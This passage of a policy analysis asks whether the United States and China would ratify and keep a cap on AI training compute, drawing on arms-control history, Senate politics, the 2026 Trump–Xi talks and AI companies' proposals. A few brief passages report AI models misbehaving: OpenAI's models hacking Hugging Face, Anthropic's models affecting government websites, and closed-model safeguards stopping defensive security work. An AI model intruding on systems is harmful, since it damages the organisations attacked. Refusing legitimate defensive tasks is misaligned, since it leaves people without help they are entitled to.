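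Democracies also seem to promise more than they deliver on climate change. *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (Bättig and Bernauer, 2009) compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. Democracies made stronger political commitments, but the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous. The table shows a few of these countries, with commitment scored from 0 to 1.

| Country | Commitment score | Average yearly change in emissions per person, 1990–2004 |
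|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.95 | −0.6% |
| Norway | 0.83 | +1.8% |
| China | 0.65 | +4.4% |
| United States | 0.63 | +0.1% |
| North Korea | 0.52 | −4.6% |

Emissions depend on much more than climate policy. During the 1990s, North Korea's economy collapsed while China's grew very quickly. But Norway's record is a fair example of what Bättig and Bernauer call a "words-deeds" gap. They found that democracies had particular trouble with transport, where cutting emissions may mean restricting how people travel.

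A cap on training would burden ordinary voters much less, since it would apply to a few companies rather than millions of drivers. The gap between what a state promises and what it does might therefore be smaller for AI, at least until a rival appeared to be cheating or companies persuaded officials that the cap was making the country lose its lead.

### Rivals with numerical limits

The evidence so far mostly concerns large groups of states. A compute cap agreed by the United States and China would be more like an arms agreement between rival great powers, and those have a worse record of compliance.

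Of 22 binding limits on conventional arms in Europe since the First World War, 13 fully succeeded, 5 partly succeeded and 4 failed. These categories are based on scores from 0 to 1 that reflect how long each agreement lasted, whether it is still in force, and whether the parties went to war and why. Eight of the agreements involved great-power rivalry and set numerical limits on each country's forces.

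| Type of agreement | Number | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power rivalry and national numerical limits | 8 | 2 |
| All others | 14 | 11 |

The two successes were the settlements after the Second World War and the 1990 treaty on German reunification, neither of which was an ordinary bargain between equal rivals. Agreements that only demilitarised a particular place, such as the Åland Islands between Sweden and Finland, did much better, even when great powers were rivals. The clearest path to failure was for great-power rivals to set national limits without demilitarising any territory or giving an outside body a role in carrying out the agreement.

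Four agreements followed that path, but not all of them failed outright. The London naval treaties and the 1935 Anglo-German naval agreement scored 0. The 1987 missile treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev scored 0.6, and the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces across Europe scored 0.4. Both later treaties had inspections and lasted many years before they broke down.

There are only twenty-two cases, and one researcher judged how successful each was. The scores also measure whether agreements lasted more than whether states complied with them. An agreement can collapse even if everyone obeyed it, because the balance of power has shifted and one side no longer likes the terms. The same could easily happen to a fixed cap on compute if training methods kept improving and one side improved them faster.

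An outside body might help states keep to a limit. In the European cases, peacekeepers and monitoring missions made it harder for either side to misreport what the other was doing. However, the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine had monitors and still failed. The draft by Scher and colleagues creates a technical body but gives the United States and China control of the council above it.

### Who inside a state could notice a breach?

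No country has had a compute cap, so any account of how a breach would be discovered is inference. A company might break the cap without its government's knowledge, or the government might order the breach itself. A determined dictatorship could probably catch its own companies about as well as a democracy could, but it is much less likely to reveal a breach it had ordered.

Large training runs use a great deal of electricity, so power companies might notice them. How much they could see depends on the cap. The next table assumes a 30-day run on H100 chips, at the speed implied by Scher and colleagues' figures and about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

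| Size of run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 370 | 0.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3,700 | 5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 37,000 | 50 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 370,000 | 500 megawatts |

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about half the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a company could not connect such a site to the grid without being noticed. A run just over the 10²⁴ cap that Scher and colleagues propose would use about as much power as 400 American homes, which would not stand out to a power company. Newer chips need less electricity for the same work, and a violator could reduce the power draw further by spreading the run over six months. A strict cap would therefore be harder for domestic actors to police, as well as harder to ratify.

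Electricity bills can't show what a data centre's chips are doing, because training a banned model may use about as much power as answering customers' questions. The people who would know are the engineers who run the training, and perhaps the managers who pay for it.

In a democracy, those engineers could go to a regulator, a legislator or a newspaper. Courts could order a company to hand over its records, and in some countries campaigners could sue a government that failed to enforce its own law. These checks work best against a private company. If an army ran the project, engineers who spoke out could go to prison under secrecy laws, and judges usually defer to governments on military secrets.

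Staff in a closed dictatorship would have nowhere safe to report a breach that the leadership had ordered. They might have to leave the country first, as a Soviet biological weapons scientist did in 1989. Outsiders can sometimes detect a violation without an informant, as when foreign scientists traced banned CFC emissions to eastern China by measuring the air. But a training run leaves no chemical trace to measure.

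Companies may also want their government to comply. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* describes an argument that nuclear power plant operators will press leaders to obey the NPT, because a violation could cut off their supplies. Harvard's Belfer Center reports that such sanctions cost states with nuclear energy programmes more. Among states that sought nuclear weapons, those with energy programmes were also more likely to face American sanctions, possibly because a civilian industry makes a country easier to watch.

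Cloud companies that depend on imported chips would have a similar reason to lobby for compliance. This gives foreign suppliers the most influence over states that can't make advanced chips. They would have less influence over the United States, or over China as its own chip industry improves.

### What inspectors could supply

International inspections matter most where staff, courts and newspapers can't expose a government's violations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well inspections worked under three kinds of nuclear agreement: the NPT and similar treaties, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and test bans. For each kind, the strongest system in widespread use had no known major failures and had detected the few known serious violations.

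That record may look better than it is, because a successful violation would remain unknown. Under the NPT's earlier, weaker inspection system, inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition found that Iraq, an NPT member, had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms that inspectors count as enough for a bomb.

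The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, responded by claiming more authority to look for hidden sites, and 133 countries have since accepted a stricter set of rules. The agency still largely missed a secret Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007. It relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared sites.

Baker thinks that inspectors could manage an AI treaty about as well if governments prepare for it. Engineers would need to develop chips that can show what kind of work they have done without revealing the owner's code or data. Governments would also need to set up a modest inspection system early, with enough legal authority to expand it quickly. Nearly all states already disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and Washington and Moscow even told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. Baker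 doesn't expect states to find it harder to disclose the locations of their data centres.

Hidden chips would be the hardest problem, as hidden uranium was. The $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips smuggled into China would have been equivalent to at most about 32,000 H100s. That many chips in one place could perform nearly 10²⁶ operations in a month, more than 80 times the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft. A tenth of them could exceed the cap in a few days.

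Finding a violation doesn't end it. Inspectors helped reveal that North Korea was cheating on the NPT, but it left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. If a state left an AI treaty and refused to give up its large chip clusters, the other members would have to choose between sanctions, sabotage and an attack on its data centres, and their own legislatures and generals would also influence that choice.

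## Would the United States accept and keep limits on compute or models?

The Senate can vote on an AI treaty only if the president sends it one, and Donald Trump has shown little interest in doing that. In September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But the politics around him are changing. The heads of several leading AI companies want Congress to regulate the companies, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trump's Treasury secretary is talking to Beijing about AI safety. A loose cap is conceivable in the next few years. A strict one looks very unlikely unless there is a serious accident or the president changes his mind.

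### The Senate from January 2027

Mary Peltola's victory in Alaska brought the Democrats to 56 Senate seats, including two senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). They also won the House (Electoral-vote.com, *The End of an Era*, 2026). Republicans keep control until the new Congress meets in January. The table shows what each route to a limit would require in the new Congress if all 100 senators vote.

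| Route | Votes needed in the Senate | Republicans needed if all 56 Democrats agree | Democrats needed if all 44 Republicans agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 | 11 | 23 |
| Congressional-executive agreement that opponents try to block | 60 | 4 | 16 |
| The same agreement with a fast-track vote | 51 | 0 | 7 |
| Law passed over the president's veto | 67 | 11 | 23 |

A Democratic president would need the Republican votes in the third column. Thirteen Republicans voted for New START in 2010 and only four for the test ban in 1999, so getting eleven would be difficult but has a precedent. Trump would need the Democratic votes in the last column, and he may already have some of them. In September, 17 senators from the Democratic side asked him to negotiate a formal agreement with China on guardrails for frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump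 To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. If all of them are still in the Senate and every Republican followed the president, he would need six votes besides theirs for a treaty.

Both assumptions are generous. Some Republican hawks would probably object to any deal with Beijing, and the 17 senators never mentioned a compute cap. They wanted standards for developing and testing models, human control of autonomous systems, and technology to verify that both sides were complying. They also spoke of protecting American "leadership in AI", which a senator could later give as a reason to vote against a cap.

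Democrats may also not want to give Trump a success. After the election, their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, promised "legislative razor wire" against him (CBS News' *2026 Senate midterm election results as Democrats win control* (2026)). Such partisanship would make a treaty harder to get through the Senate, but a senator who had publicly asked for an agreement would find it awkward to vote against one.

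A few Democrats want much more than guardrails. Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason argued that the bill would criminalise existing AI. It has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI.

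Either ban would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so it would face the objection that American CFC makers raised after the 1978 aerosol ban. It would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. But such a law could help a later treaty, because companies already under a domestic ban would have a reason to want their foreign rivals under the same rule.

Republicans disagree about regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation, so few Republican senators wanted to defend it. Two months later the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before releasing them. Hawley is probably the Republican senator best placed to vouch for an AI treaty, as Sam Nunn might have vouched for SALT II. But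 he is better known for fighting technology companies than for judging a rival's weapons, so his word on Chinese compliance might carry less weight.

The party as a whole has moved slowly. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act on the companies' appeals. The election is only weak evidence that voters wanted something different. Peltola, for example, campaigned on the cost of living.

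### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026, and AI came up at the last two meetings. On 24 September, hours before he received Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning that the Justice Department could deal with any harm. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted the post with his officials' talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met a Chinese vice premier in New York that week and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

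Trump and Xi then agreed to set up an AI safety channel and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the United States and China would go on competing but should share testing methods and have a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At the meeting on 19 November, the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition, which a treaty banning it would need.

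The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included the pledge.

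None of this amounts to accepting limits, because a hotline doesn't require either side to build less and a televised remark can't be ratified. Joe Biden and Xi made a similar statement in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A year later the Trump administration voted against the UN resolution asking for human control of nuclear command. Washington seems more willing to make loose promises to Beijing than to accept a text that other countries wrote.

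The channel could still matter later, because a treaty would need officials who know their counterparts, and governments that already report incidents to each other have them. The United States also tightened limits on chip exports just before Shenzhen, so talking about safety evidently did not require it to loosen them.

### Does the hawk's advantage fit Trump?

Trump looks like a president who could win public support for a deal with China. He is a Republican who has imposed heavy tariffs on Chinese goods, and in the 2017 survey experiment respondents forgave a hawk for conciliating China much more readily than they forgave a dove.

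His record on technology is less hawkish. He eased chip controls in return for minerals, and many members of Congress want tougher controls than he does. In the ratification model, a hawk's signature reassures senators, but his would do less to reassure Republicans who think he puts commercial gains before security.

However, he is hard to persuade on regulation itself. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) criticised him for saying that no regulation was needed. If a president with that record supported a cap, undecided senators could reasonably conclude that something had alarmed him. This argument applies the same logic to a different reputation, and nobody has tested it.

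Ronald Reagan may be a closer precedent. His party lost the Senate in the 1986 midterms, but the new Senate, with 55 Democrats, still approved his missile treaty with Moscow almost unanimously. Trump will face a Senate with 56 Democrats. But Reagan wanted the treaty, and Trump has said most consistently that he doesn't want limits on AI.

### What the AI companies want

On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles:

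- risk assessments that the law requires
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve themselves with little human help
- pacing the frontier of AI

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarises a proposal under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training runs or releases. Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply.

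Leaders of other companies spoke up within hours. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and said companies should have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

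These proposals would bind companies, but they are not compute caps. A 60-day wait only delays a developer. OpenAI's thresholds concern capability, which is harder to measure than FLOP, so companies have more room to dispute whether they have reached one. Amodei also rejects stopping or pausing development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls. That would leave Chinese developers with fewer chips under any agreement, giving Beijing an obvious reason to object.

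So the companies that want limits favour ones they could meet and that apply to every competitor. DuPont took much the same position on CFCs, but AI developers face no federal threat like the EPA's. State laws come closest, such as California's, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not cap what they build.

Some evidence suggests the appeals are sincere. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at both companies believe their most powerful internal models are not safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

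Other parts of the industry have different interests. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has been less enthusiastic about regulation than the other chief executives. Nvidia would lose sales under a cap and has lobbied against rules that would require it to track its chips. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a distributor of models that anyone can download, told the Security Council that the bigger danger is a few companies and countries controlling AI. His firm had experienced this in the summer, when OpenAI's models hacked it and the safeguards on closed American models stopped his staff from using them for defence. They used an open Chinese model instead.

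The companies' political spending has not always matched their public positions. Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates who favour light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who by November 2026 was calling for limits on superintelligence. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group on the other side. Senators who receive an appeal for limits from one part of the industry can expect opposition from another, and both sides have campaign money.

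### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders write the rules to suit themselves. Sacks argued that a large company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of testing and auditing, but that these requirements don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Critics on the left share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah also wants regulation, but designed by someone other than Anthropic and OpenAI.

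Safety advocates reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. This counters the claim that small models need no rules, but it does not reduce the costs that worry Sacks.

A compute cap partly avoids the problem of regulatory capture, because it would restrict the largest developers most and barely affect a start-up that trains models far below the cap. A legislator worried about capture could therefore prefer a simple cap to a complicated system of audits, which is roughly the opposite of what the companies have proposed. The charge of capture would have more force if the cap protected the current leaders, because companies that had already trained models near the limit could keep selling them while newcomers had less chance to catch up.

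Capture also affects how much a senator can learn from a company's endorsement. If Anthropic would benefit from limits on its American rivals whether or not China complied, senators could learn little from its support about whether a treaty was safe, just as they could learn little from a dovish president's. Support from Nvidia, which would lose sales, would be more convincing.

AI chief executives are poor messengers. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports complaints from both parties. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wants his party to campaign against the industry's political money.

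Anthropic made things worse for itself by proposing a safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws. The company had said it opposed overriding them unless strong federal rules replaced them, and one of its policy officials later retreated from parts of the bill. Gold (2026) reports in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress before the election, but a Congress more open to regulation would not necessarily be more receptive to them.

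The administration has so far backed a voluntary accord, which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) sums up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it did, companies would face binding duties for the first time under Trump, but the accord covers how they manage their models and sets no limit on size.

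### The Pentagon as a customer

The armed forces already depend on the companies a cap would restrict. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use" of the models.

Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the label. By late September Amodei was back at the White House with Trump.

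This dispute was about who decides how the armed forces use existing models. Officers who resent a supplier's restrictions might still accept a treaty that their president had negotiated and that also restrained the Chinese army. But the department must consider these models important to have fought so hard over them. Since it buys much the same technology as everyone else, a cap on companies would also limit what it could buy, unless it trained larger models itself under an exemption. An exemption for American forces would give China a reason to demand one too, and if both had one, the cap would not cover military use, which each side fears most.

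The Joint Chiefs have not said publicly what they would want in return for supporting a compute cap. A president who took office wanting a treaty would be wise to ask them early.

### What the public thinks

Most Americans want rules for AI. A majority see AI as bad for society, according to an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll that Curi cites. In an older, more specific survey from spring 2025, Gallup had about 3,100 adults choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed.

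The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits, surveyed 2,000 adults that autumn. Sixty-four percent said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Five percent wanted it developed as fast as possible. The institute wrote the questions, and "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to support, so the Gallup result is better evidence.

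Neither question mentions a treaty or China. A senator who opposed a cap would say that it helped China. Support would probably fall once voters heard that argument, although it could fall well below 80 percent and still be a majority.

Limits on AI have one advantage over nuclear arms control, because voters notice AI. People who use AI at work or live near a planned data centre may pay more attention, which would give legislators more reason to fear them. But these voters may care more about jobs and electricity bills than about training runs, and Congress could respond to those worries without limiting compute.

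### The case against acceptance, and the case for it

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, make the fullest case against limits. They argue that the United States has the most to lose because it leads in AI, that governments cheat on arms agreements when they feel threatened, and that illiberal governments will not consider themselves bound at all. Verification worked for nuclear weapons, they say, because the materials were scarce and bulky, but checking an AI system would require access to models, data and code that companies and governments would refuse to hand over. They conclude that it would be "foolish for the United States to tie its own hands".

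The argument that limits would endanger the American lead depends on the argument that China would cheat. If both countries obeyed a cap, it would tend to preserve the lead in the short run, since China would have to stop too. The lead would be in danger only if China cheated or found more efficient training methods first. A dictatorship can sign a treaty and violate it on a huge scale, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. But the Soviet Union also destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under the 1987 treaty while American inspectors watched, so it is too strong to conclude that the United States should never accept binding limits.

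The verification argument fits a treaty that requires models to be safe or "aligned" much better than it fits a compute cap, because inspectors can count chips without reading anyone's code. Companies have also become less protective than McBride and Thierer expected, since Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. But a company that welcomes these evaluators could still fight to keep out Chinese inspectors.

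The same fear of a rival is also a reason to accept limits. If American companies can't control what they are building, as several of their leaders now say, a Chinese company probably can't either, and American restraint alone wouldn't protect Americans from a Chinese accident. Only an agreement with China could. The United States also has unusual leverage to negotiate one while China still wants American chips.

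This case requires senators to believe both that the danger is serious and that China would keep its word. The companies' warnings may have helped persuade them of the danger, but nothing has yet established that China would comply. A working incident hotline would give senators a little evidence. A trial in which each side counted the chips in a few of the other's data centres would give them much more, and it would not need 67 Senate votes.

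Acceptance would also depend on how strict the cap was. California's rules apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A cap above the largest planned runs would meet much less resistance than that ceiling.

### Would an American commitment last?

The United States has already adopted and dropped a small compute rule. In October 2023 Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The rule only required reports and no treaty backed it, so it was easy to revoke.

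Trump has also left a Senate-approved treaty. In 2019 he took the United States out of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan had signed. He had better grounds than for some other withdrawals, because Russia had violated the treaty, as NATO agreed. China might still conclude that the United States will stay in an agreement only as long as the next president wants to.

Companies could challenge a cap in court. McBride and Thierer raise the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be speech. A limit on the number of operations would not restrict what anyone may express, so the government would have a reasonable defence. The ban on some AI research in Scher and colleagues' draft would be more vulnerable, especially if it stopped scientists from publishing.

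The cap's legal basis would also affect whether the United States could keep it. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a 1977 emergency law did not allow Trump to impose tariffs. If a president used an old emergency law to cap domestic training, a court could strike down the cap and cause the United States to break its promise. Congress could prevent this involuntary defection by clearly authorizing the cap in law before the treaty took effect.

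Engineers who reported that a company had exceeded the cap would have some protection, because California's law protects employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks. A federal law that overrode state rules could remove that protection. The concern many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI already feel makes it more likely that someone would speak up. Evaluators working inside the companies could also witness a violation.

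Relying on the companies' own reports would be less wise. At the September gathering with Trump, Amodei did not mention safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about them on 8 October and published an account the next day. One official accused it of "hiding the ball", while Anthropic says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete. Even if that is true, a secret training run could finish before such a slow report arrived.

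Democratic committee chairs could press for money for inspectors and call company executives to testify, but they could not make a reluctant administration enforce the cap. Trump's term runs until January 2029.

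## Would China accept and keep limits on compute or models?

China's legislature would almost certainly approve any AI treaty the Communist Party's leadership sent it, whereas a US treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Chinese companies also could not fund candidates who opposed it. Acceptance would depend on whether Xi Jinping and the officials around him saw an advantage in the treaty. Since the early 1990s China has accepted binding limits mostly when it gave up little by doing so or when refusing would have left it isolated. A cap high enough to restrict American developers first would fit that pattern, but a strict cap that left China permanently behind would not.

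### The limits China has accepted

Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, describe how, in the 1990s, China came to sign three major treaties it had denounced for years. The table also lists China's main environmental commitments and its promises to restrict exports.

| Agreement | China's decision | What it required of China | Likely reasons |
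|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and missile export limits | Pledges from 1988 | Fewer sales to Iran and Pakistan | American rewards and sanctions |
| Montreal Protocol | Joined 1991 | An end to CFC production | Foreign money |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Joined 1992 | Little, since China kept its weapons | Wide support for the treaty, security |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Signed 1996, not ratified | No more nuclear tests | Image, foreign pressure |
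| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ratified 1997 | Foreign inspections of factories | Image, chemical trade |
| Kigali Amendment | Accepted 2021 | Gradual cuts in HFC coolants | Climate diplomacy, a slow timetable |

American pressure did little to bring China into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*. Chinese leaders had noticed how many countries supported the treaty and decided that it served their security. The equivalent for AI would be a treaty that let China keep its largest models while stopping most other countries from building any that large.

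Money mattered more for the Montreal Protocol. China stayed out in 1987 and joined in 1991, after members had agreed to a fund that would pay developing countries' costs. China became the fund's largest recipient. The Kigali Amendment added climate-warming HFCs to the protocol, and China was the world's largest producer of them. But the amendment gives China until 2045 to cut HFCs by 80 percent, and companies already had substitutes to sell.

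The Chemical Weapons Convention offers the best evidence that China will admit foreign inspectors. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 inspections, an average of one every two weeks, and 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. The State Council Information Office gives these figures in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) and describes them as the highest of any member. The total partly reflects the size of China's chemical industry, but inspecting a chemical plant is at least as intrusive as counting chips in a data centre.

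### Why China stopped nuclear testing

The test ban is the closest precedent for a compute cap, because it restricted China's own weapons while China was behind. The United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, and China only 45. Chinese officers and weapons scientists argued during the negotiations that the country was "not technically ready" to stop.

China carried out six nuclear tests between June 1994 and July 1996, more than twice its usual rate, while it negotiated the treaty. Its diplomats asked for an exception for peaceful explosions and disputed the inspection rules, which probably gave its scientists more time. Japan suspended grant aid in protest, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan complained about the environmental effects. After France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. In June it announced that it would stop after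 one more test, and then dropped its main objections to the treaty.

The Foreign Ministry had argued that China's reputation was at stake and that the treaty would encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further. The leadership accepted this argument against the military's advice. Gill and Medeiros suggest another reason, that China's warhead designs may have been more advanced than Western analysts believed. If so, China gave up less by ending nuclear tests than the generals claimed.

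China might likewise negotiate slowly over AI while its developers finished a round of large training runs, and agree to a cap once they no longer needed to exceed it.

Neither China nor the United States has ratified the nuclear test ban treaty. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret test in June 2020. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation "entirely groundless" at its press conference on February 25. Robert Floyd, who heads the test ban organisation, said its network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more. The network had recorded two much smaller events but could not determine their cause, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The treaty has ways to investigate small explosions, but only after it enters into force. A compute cap that both governments signed but never ratified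 could produce the same kind of dispute over training runs too small to detect from outside.

### What American pressure achieved

In the 1980s Chinese companies sold nuclear technology and missiles to countries that Washington did not want to have them. Medeiros credits American policy with much of the later improvement, and argues that it worked when China accepted the principle behind the limit, its government could control the exporters, and its foreign policy did not depend on the sales.

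All three became more favourable for nuclear exports during the 1990s. Even so, a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium after China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under threat of sanctions, Beijing promised in 1996 to stop helping nuclear facilities that international inspectors did not monitor. The following year it promised not to start new nuclear projects with Iran, although the treaty allowed them. In return, the Clinton administration activated a dormant agreement on nuclear trade.

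Missiles were harder to limit. An informal group of countries had agreed to restrict missiles that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Chinese companies helped Iran produce a missile with a range of 180 kilometres, which was within the limit, but some of the technology could also help Iran build longer-range missiles.

The Foreign Ministry often lost arguments with exporters. When it objected to arms deals, officials of the military-owned company Polytechnologies replied that it was "wrong to sacrifice the number one mission for the sake of foreign affairs". The mission was to raise money for China's modernisation.

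Scholars disagree about whether China's attitude also changed. Johnston (2007) argues in *Social States* that taking part in international security bodies made Chinese diplomats more willing to accept limits, through imitation, social influence and persuasion. Medeiros also thinks contact with foreign specialists helped China build a community of arms control experts, and the Foreign Ministry set up an arms control department in 1997. But Gill and Medeiros found that officials justified signing the test ban by citing national interest, which fits concern for China's image better than a change of beliefs.

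Medeiros adds that Chinese officials came to see promises made only to Washington as political favours that depended on good relations, and that China reversed some of them over American missile defence plans. China could likewise abandon an AI limit it had promised only to the United States if the two countries quarrelled over Taiwan.

### Who decides in Beijing

Xi leads the party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He also heads the party commissions on cyberspace and national security. Below him, several agencies have a stake in AI:

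- The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy and the location of data centres.
- The industry and science ministries promote the technology.
- The Cyberspace Administration regulates the internet and writes many of the rules for AI services.
- The Foreign Ministry negotiates.

The Foreign Ministry won the argument over nuclear testing, but few civilian agencies had a stake in nuclear tests. The ministries responsible for economic growth have much more to lose from limits on AI, and they already help to write China's international plans. The planning commission and other departments issued the July 2026 plan for cooperation on AI, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The industry ministry helped guide a separate plan on AI ethics, as CADE reports in *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*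 (2026).

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies China's treaties. It very rarely rejects what the leadership proposes, but the leadership can leave a treaty with it indefinitely. The government submitted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty around 2000, and the committee has still not voted on it.

### Is Xi's China a personalist regime?

Way and Weeks linked personalist rule to the pursuit of nuclear weapons. They did not count Jiang Zemin, who led China when it signed the test ban, as a personalist ruler, and their data end before Xi took power.

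Xi's China looks much more personalist than Jiang's. The legislature removed the president's term limit in 2018, and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022 with allies in the top posts. The party expelled one vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission in October 2025, and three months later the government announced an investigation of the other, Zhang Youxia. Few officers could now safely oppose a limit that Xi wanted. But frightened officers might hide violations from him, as Soviet officials did from Gorbachev.

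The party still matters, because Xi governs through its committees and plans, and ministries bargain over policy. If this makes China mainly a party regime, a limit would take longer to agree on but would probably survive a change of leader. If China is personalist, Xi could accept or abandon a limit quickly. His government dropped its strict Covid controls within weeks in late 2022, after defending them for almost three years. Under Goldfien's theory, too, the leader's own preference is decisive where voters can't remove him.

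The treaty record loosely fits the personalist reading. China stopped nuclear testing and opened its chemical plants to international inspectors under Jiang. Under Xi it has joined the Arms Trade Treaty and the Kigali Amendment, neither of which constrains an important weapons programme, and the Pentagon's estimate of its nuclear warheads has risen from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600. But Xi has faced a more hostile United States than Jiang did, and nobody has offered him a treaty like the test ban.

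### Companies and provinces

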